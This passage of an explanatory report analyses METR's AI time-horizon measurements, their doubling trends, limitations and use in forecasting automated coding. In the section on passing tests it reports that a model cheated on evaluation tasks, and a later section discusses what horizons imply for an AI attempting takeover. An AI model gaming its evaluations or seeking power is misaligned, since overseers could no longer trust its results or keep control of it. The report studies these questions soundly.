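| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.54 to 0.69.

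The slope can matter as much as the horizon. A second agent with the same two-hour horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, more than double the first agent's, but only an 8% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A company that wanted dependable help with short jobs would prefer the second agent, but the first would be more worrying where an AI can attempt a hard task many times and needs to succeed only once.

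METR does not publish 99% horizons, although the same curve gives one of about 36 seconds for the first agent. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

An AI's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time those tasks take people. It is often mistaken for how long the AI can work on its own. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in half an hour. Three days of unattended work that produced nothing useful would not raise an agent's horizon.

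A collection of separate short tasks does not count as one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. It wants tasks that are hard to split, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

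An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if the agent had an even chance on every task, because a second attempt is useless on a task that the agent always fails.

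### The trend from 2019 to early 2026

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The horizon of OpenAI's o3, the best model that Kwa and colleagues measured, was 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings longer. They plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the points fell close to a straight line, which means the growth was exponential. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

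METR was more confident in the doubling time than in the horizon of any particular model. Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, and a suite with many tasks that are easy for AI will make every model's horizon too long. If all the horizons are twice what they should be, the doubling time is still right. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since doubling times changed by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty in human completion times. A problem that affects only the longer tasks could still distort the trend, for instance if METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks.

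Kwa and colleagues also saw signs that growth had sped up. o3's horizon was well above the long-run trend, and the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards appeared closer to five months.

In January 2026, METR revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and changed 53 others, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. The revision changed the recent trend much more than the long-run one:

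| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns.)

Recent growth looked faster partly because the new suite lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall. But these shifts mean that a doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as on AI progress.

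### Running out of hard tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the revised suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Without them, it can tell that the horizon is long but can't estimate its length.

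The confidence intervals show this. The rows below are METR's estimates from the January revision, except the last, which comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
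| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the central estimates were exact, the horizon would have more than doubled in that time. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the figures for how long those tasks take humans are guesses. But the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is as high as the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

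On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The figure is best read as a lower limit, and it could not show whether the horizon was two working days or two weeks, so it could not show whether growth had sped up again.

### The November 2026 update

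METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work that depends on judgement, where models did worse.

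OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes both figures to the technology publication The Information. A working week is about 40 hours, nearly 700 times the 3.5-minute horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

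Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but the first paper's figure was seven months. Four months is close to the doubling time that METR found in January 2026 for models since 2023. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than that but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The increase from 89 days is not good evidence that progress has slowed, because the tasks have changed.

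It is much clearer that the horizons of recent models double faster than every seven months. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and reaching 40 hours from there takes 2.9 doublings. At seven months each, that would have taken until the summer of 2027, but it took a year at most.

### Extending the trend

Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the starting point is instead 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon must double just over twice to reach a working month. That would take about 7 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and about 14 if it doubles every 7. The 80% rows below assume that the 80% horizon stays at one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

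| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month at 50% | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working month at 80% | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) at 50% | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 |
| One working year at 80% | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |

The starting point has little effect on these dates. ErnestScribbler estimates that if human times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would move every date by about four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower. The choice of doubling time matters more, moving the date for a working year at 50% by about 19 months.

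The table's figures also depend on growth staying exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

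Growth could slow if its recent causes run out. Newsroom America credits much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, the practice on checkable problems that Ord described. Companies can raise the share of their computing power devoted to this training only until it takes up most of the total. After that, they need more computing power or better methods to keep up the pace.

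METR measures only some public models, so a company could reach any of these horizons internally before the public record shows it. The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. If the horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter and grows at the same rate, that field is about two years behind at the faster doubling time and nearly four years behind at the slower one.

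## What a task-length horizon leaves undefined

The newest AI models have a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, on METR's tasks. How much work that represents depends on whose working time is counted, what the work is, how often the AI has to succeed and who checks the result. METR had to choose each of these, and other reasonable choices would give very different figures. In January, METR (2026) published *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, in which Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, lists what the measure can't show.

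### Whose time counts

Suppose a program's maintainer can fix a bug in one hour. A freelancer who has never seen the program might need eight, mostly to read the code. METR would call this an eight-hour task, because the people it times are new to the work. But a company that gave the job to an AI would save only one hour of the maintainer's time. If insiders were always eight times faster than newcomers, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to five hours of an insider's work.

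METR says that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an established professional's work, because that work draws on past conversations and unwritten knowledge of the project. METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to the project, since the AI is new to it too. This is a fair way to compare ability, but it doesn't show how much of an employer's labour the AI would replace.

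How long a task takes a person depends on skill as well as familiarity. Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than METR's contractors. AI would have to replace these engineers to automate AI research, so METR's horizons probably overstate how much of their time AI could save.

A task's length also depends on whether the people being timed can use AI. METR let the people who attempted its RE-Bench tasks use language models, whereas *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different benchmark, assumes a median AI researcher working without AI. If a task takes ten hours unaided and four hours with an assistant, an AI that can only just manage it has a horizon of ten hours or four, depending on which time is used. The difference will grow as assistants improve.

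Human completion times vary a lot even when everyone agrees on what kind of person to time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, METR, 2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody completed the task and researchers had to estimate its length, 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four. If human times were systematically off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

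The longest tasks in the suite probably take less time than METR estimates, because the estimates are noisy and a task can rank among the longest because its time was overestimated. Barry thinks correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler's correction for people's failed attempts raises the horizons, so the two corrections might roughly cancel out.

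### Which tasks and fields

When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. At those ratios, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

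In some fields, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship for understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa mentions a puzzling case in software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with AI's success, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

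A horizon means very little in a field where success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI completes 55% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. METR's curve would give it a 50% horizon of about 77 minutes. If the next model does about five percentage points better at every length, it completes half of the ten-hour tasks, so its horizon is ten hours. The horizon has grown almost eightfold, but anyone using the two models would struggle to notice the difference.

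METR answers that it measures software tasks, where length predicts success well, and that it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. A critic replied on Transformer, a newsletter about AI, that those other fields are not independent evidence, because many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models heavily for the same benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating the agreement between fields as confirmation, but it doesn't show that the growth is false in any of them.

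Even within software, doubling the length of task an AI can handle does not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so an AI whose horizon grows from 4 minutes to 15 has improved much less than METR's chart suggests. They used results from 26 AIs, and their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did on all twelve measures they tried.

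The flat stretch mostly affects models from GPT-4's era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the old ones, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt recent horizons, but it is a reason to be careful about future ones. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If one-week and one-month tasks are about equally hard for AI, a single new model could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply in that range, the same increase could take years.

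### Which success rate

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Someone deciding which jobs to give it would care more about the 80% horizon, or an even shorter one for a higher success rate. Kwa thinks some work is only worth automating if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. This applies especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

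METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much like the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. But the two are not independent measurements, because METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results. Results on easy tasks therefore affect the estimate for hard ones, and vice versa.

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and the curve fitted to its results has to be fairly shallow to allow for those failures. A shallow curve also falls slowly on long tasks, where there is little data to correct it. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now did at least as well on every task. Its 80% horizon rose, as expected, and almost doubled.

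It is also unclear whether the same success rate should apply to tasks of every length. METR's human testers failed about half the time on the longer tasks, so an AI that succeeds half the time may already match them there, but the same rate would be very poor on one-minute tasks. For this reason, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that AI's success rate should be compared with people's, and that METR's trends probably understate how quickly AI is approaching human level. But according to Kwa, METR's testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so their failures are poor evidence of what people can do.

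### Why the trend is steadier than the level

Small changes in method can move a single model's horizon a long way. Barry's results for Opus 4.6 were:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Assume success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for noise and leave out public tasks | 5.3 hours |

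The public tasks made such a difference because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The trend can still be fairly accurate, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, AI would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies. The delay would be one year if horizons double every 3.6 months, or nearly two years if they double every seven months. This is why doubling times barely moved in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Kwa considers the slope the most important result of the original paper.

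Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests another reason for the trend's stability. Their method gives each AI an ability score that isn't measured in human time. Once rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be tracking general ability on its tasks, with hours as an approximate label. That supports the claim that AI is improving steadily, but weakens the claim that a particular point on the line means 40 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly treats horizons on mathematical puzzles as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline.

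None of this helps if the error changes over time. METR had few human times for its longest tasks, and only recent models do well enough for those tasks to affect their horizons much. METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Suppose horizons seem to double seven times in two years, but the latest ones are twice as long as they should be. Then there were only six doublings, and the doubling time is 4 months instead of 3.4.

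Even a reliable record of past horizons also leaves future ones uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Passing a test and producing usable work

METR scores its tasks automatically, so an agent can succeed with code that passes every test but that nobody would want to maintain. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole.

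This would be hard to fix with better tests, since AI companies can train models on anything a computer can grade. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, METR would more or less have to build more realistic training tasks than the companies do.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent has passed a task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating attempts and whether it counted them as successes.

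Judgement is even harder to test. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had managed before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information, weaknesses that the software results alone would not have revealed.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks meant to test this kind of judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two:

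- **Designing evaluations.** Models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful.
- **Scoring philosophical arguments.** Models had to rate arguments, and did worse than people.

METR (2026) used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The second task probably comes from that dataset.

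The models seem to be improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps the best designs were competent but not worth running, though it is unclear from the summary how METR set its bar.

Time is a poor measure of difficulty for open-ended work such as designing evaluations. One researcher might spend a day on an evaluation that turns out to be worthless, while a better one quickly thinks of a good idea. Giving the first researcher another day may not help. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. He welcomed the new tasks but said much more research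 was needed.

### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

If models are worse at messy work, their horizons on real jobs should be shorter than the ones METR measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they are tens of times shorter, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Google's come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned to them than on METR's original suite.

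Naam compares 80% horizons. The benchmark horizons are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Naam converts these scores into METR-style horizons.

| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
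| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict.

These figures could be consistent with OpenAI's other claims, though the two seem hard to reconcile. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could manage some tasks of that length and still fail more than a fifth of the time on ordinary half-hour requests, because the announcement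 is about what AI can do on suitable tasks, while the figures measure how reliably it does whatever employees ask.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may not be the ideal measure, which matters most for the largest multiples. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a fifth of its 50% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% implies more than 130 hours at 50%. That is over three times the 40 hours that METR's update gives for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. Starting from 40 hours instead, the 80% horizon would be about 8 hours at the usual ratio, or 4 hours at Opus 4.6's ratio. Those are 40 and 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Both multiples are smaller than 133 but still very large, and they agree quite well with Naam's multiple of 33 for matched models.

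Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's. Until it does, the objection remains possible, but little public evidence supports it.

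The third objection is that employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because the data doesn't exist or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an AI must complete 94% of the possible ones. If its success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example, with a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon will be about five times shorter than if every request were possible, while its 50% horizon will shrink by only a third. If 20% or more of requests are impossible, an AI can't have an 80% horizon, however capable it is.

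Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it. People would fail them too, so a fair comparison would need employees' own success rate on the same requests. It would also need to account for how well OpenAI's researchers know their projects, since they would finish many tasks faster than METR's newcomers.

Naam's evidence about growth is weaker than the evidence about the current gap, because it covers only a few months and the mix of tasks was probably changing. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and that the agents were succeeding more often. If people give AI harder tasks of the same length as it improves, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the AI's ability. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they are less like the work people do in their jobs.

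### Which dangers a horizon bears on

Horizons are most relevant to the danger that AI will speed up AI research, because METR's tasks include the programming and machine-learning work that researchers do. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR suggested that AI might need a horizon of tens of hours to automate a substantial part of AI research. The best models have horizons of about 40 hours, so they have arguably reached that level. But METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, even though it was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks that are easy to check.

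METR could be right both times, since automating a substantial part of research is less than automating all of it. A horizon doesn't measure how large the remaining part is. Kwa says that to work out how much AI speeds up research, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the rest themselves. Doubling the horizon won't necessarily halve that time, because an AI attempting longer tasks may fail in ways that take longer to fix. The remaining work also includes choosing which experiments are worth doing. *Research taste* matters for that choice, and we can learn little about it from METR's software tasks.

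Horizons are also fairly good evidence about hacking. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and hacking resembles a benchmark task more than most work does, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again. The attacker also doesn't have to maintain the code afterwards. Even a 50% success rate could be dangerous, although real defenders may notice the first attempt. A software horizon is only indirect evidence about biological weapons, since someone still has to do the laboratory work.

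Task length is much more loosely connected with takeover. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* also attributes to METR the suggestion that AI might need a one-month horizon to do catastrophic harm to society, but its author doubts that the trend can be extended to such outcomes. The author asks whether the time horizon of their minds could sensibly describe what made Isaac Newton or James Watt unusually productive. If time horizon explains little about why some people are more effective than others, it may also explain little about what would enable an AI to seize power.

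METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve working with other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with no help at all. In Kwa's view, the question has no right answer because none of METR's tasks involve ongoing interaction with a person. An AI attempting a takeover would have to deal with people trying to stop it. It would also need a goal of gaining power, which a horizon doesn't measure.

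## Superhuman coding: several milestones under one name

Forecasters have used METR's horizons mainly to predict when AI will take over coding. When the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with one of the scenario's writers, asks why superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, Lifland first asks what kind of superhuman AI he means, because the answer depends on the milestone. "Automated coding" is ambiguous in the same way. It can refer to at least four things:

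- the share of new code that AI writes
- coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers
- a Superhuman Coder (SC), which requires AI coders far faster and more numerous than a company's engineers
- an Automated Coder (AC), which requires AI coders that a company would rather keep than its engineers

Coding uplift and the share of code written by AI change gradually, while SC and AC are thresholds. An AI company could use AI to write a very high share of its code and still be far from either threshold.

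### How much of the code AI writes

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of the four to count and the least informative. In February, METR (2026) estimated that about 4% of commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure covers only one tool, and it leaves out code that programmers paste in from a chatbot, because GitHub lists the programmer as the author. Commits also vary in size, from one character to ten thousand lines.

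Even an exact count of AI-written code wouldn't show how much AI helps. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code. If engineers spend as long giving instructions and fixing mistakes as they once spent typing that code, they are no faster than before. If the AI's code needs no attention and the other 10% takes a tenth of the original time, they are ten times faster. The share can also rise because AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have written.

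### Superhuman Coder and Automated Coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, sets a very high bar for a superhuman coder (SC). An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents must, on average, complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They must be able to code in every researcher's specialty, but people can still decide which experiments to run.

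A company with 500 research engineers would need 15,000 agents, each doing in a day what its best engineer does in six working weeks. Their speed probably matters more than their number. Kokotajlo noted that in the group's later model, making coders ten times faster helps about as much as having a hundred times as many.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now uses AC as its main coding milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines it more exactly, as the point at which the company could remove all its human coders, use 5% of its computing power to run AI coders, and work as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI.

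SC is a much stronger milestone than AC. At the company with 500 engineers, AC only requires AI to match those 500 people working without AI. An SC would also be an AC, but an AC could be hundreds of times less productive.

| What the company's AI coders can do | AC? | SC? |
|---|---|---|
| Match all 500 engineers on 5% of its computing power | Yes | No |
| Match all 500 engineers, but only on 30% of its computing power | Not by the exact definition, but perhaps by the shorter one | No |
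| Do 95% of every project almost instantly, but none of the rest | No | No |
| Run as 15,000 agents, each 30 times faster than the best engineer, on 5% of its computing power | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, uplift can be large even though the AI meets neither threshold. Engineers would only have to do the remaining 5% of each project, so they could work up to 20 times faster. But the AI could not finish a single project alone, so a company that had to choose between the AI and its engineers would have to keep the engineers.

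### A choice that no company faces

AC compares a team of only AI with a team of only people. Suppose a company's engineers could complete 100 projects a year without AI, its AI could complete 105 without engineers, and the two could complete 300 together. The company has an AC because it would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but laying them off would still cut its output by almost two-thirds. The definition allows for people to keep contributing, although the name "Automated Coder" suggests they have nothing left to contribute.

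In practice, the company would keep both. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, calling AC "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". Even imagining each choice might not settle a disagreement about whether AC had arrived, because either one could set the company back so far that it went out of business.

The reader also described a spectrum. At one end, laying off its engineers would be a catastrophe for a company. Further along, it would be a big but manageable setback. At the other end, the company has already laid them off because they weren't worth their salaries. By that last stage everyone could agree that AI had replaced them, but AC would have arrived some time before. The reader found it unclear which point on the spectrum counts as AC, unless companies move along it quickly.

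One author acknowledged these weaknesses and asked, "got a better idea?" The team had considered alternatives and thought they were all worse. That is a reasonable defence of using AC in a forecast, but it doesn't give observers a way to tell when AC has arrived.

Another reader suggested comparing what companies spend on AI with what they pay engineers. Accountants could measure this, but it wouldn't show how capable the AI is. If the price of AI halved, spending might fall even though the AI was just as capable. A company might also spend more on AI than on engineers' salaries while its engineers remained essential, just as a haulage firm might spend more on lorries than on drivers.

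The comparison with an all-human team also gets harder to make as people get used to AI. One programmer in a METR study compared working without it to crossing a city on foot when they were used to taking an Uber. If engineers lose the habit of coding without AI, or no longer understand the code it wrote, giving it up would set a company back more. The company could then meet the shorter definition of AC partly because its engineers had become worse at coding without help.

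SC would be somewhat easier to check in principle. Observers could count the agents and time them against the company's best engineer, though timing that engineer on month-long projects would be expensive. But SC might arrive well after AI has begun to change how companies do research, so it would be a worse early warning.

### Dating AC with time horizons

The AI Futures Project originally estimated when AC would arrive by extending METR's trend to the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's coders. Its model also allows for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the horizon becoming easier to double as it lengthens. Its standard for success on a task is stricter than METR's because the AI must work as fast as a typical engineer at the company and use no more than a proportionate share of computing power.

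Choosing the required horizon is the hard part. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may be sensible, given how useful a model with an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes can be, but it means his estimate depended on his impression of the model's usefulness as well as on METR's measurements.

Lifland required 125 years. He attributed the disagreement partly to Kokotajlo's view that AC could be less reliable, and partly to how they counted tasks that many people do at once. If 125 engineers spend a year on a project, it could count as a one-year task or a 125-year task. Lifland said Kokotajlo also argued, in a way he did not fully understand, that AI improves quickly enough for its horizon to stay ahead of the tasks it needs to do.

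A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that such long horizons mean much for one person's work. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does only 10 years of it, so an AI that could reliably complete 10-year tasks would already be superhuman. This is a good objection to treating 125 years as one person's task, but it doesn't apply if the figure measures a whole team's labour.

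Changing the requirement from one year to 125 years delayed AC by 14 months in the group's model. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change would add seven doublings, or about 31 months. The delay is shorter in the model because the model assumes doublings speed up.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said it was unclear what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. It described this as one of the method's two "huge weaknesses". The other was that people strongly disagree about how much doublings will speed up, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

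### titotal's critique of the original model

That second disagreement goes back to the first SC forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought SC would need a horizon of 10 years on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Both gave similar weight to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

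The choice of curve makes a large difference. The dates below use these figures but leave out the model's adjustments for cost and for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

Under superexponential growth, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, each 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. That date would be the same if the starting horizon had been one minute instead of 15.

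In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that it gave too much weight to superexponential growth without good reasons. titotal also pointed out that many different curves fit the same data, and that the model gave implausible results when run backwards. titotal thought the model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a record of passing tests against data, and that people should not base major life decisions on it.

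AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that many curves fit the data and that the team had not argued well for superexponential growth. It also acknowledged a bug in how the model estimated the speed-up from AI on the way to SC. For example, if AI makes research 1.1 times faster today and will make it 8.5 times faster at SC, the team meant the halfway figure to be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the median date for SC by about nine months.

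Another critic, Peter Johnson, also found problems, and the team paid each of them $500. After the team made all the corrections and a few of its own, the median from Lifland's version of the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team considers this normal for a new field and says 30% is still substantial.

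The bug also caused most of the trouble with running the model backwards. After the team fixed it, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better, but the exponential version matched them worse. The team said it had been lucky, because it had not tried this test before publishing.

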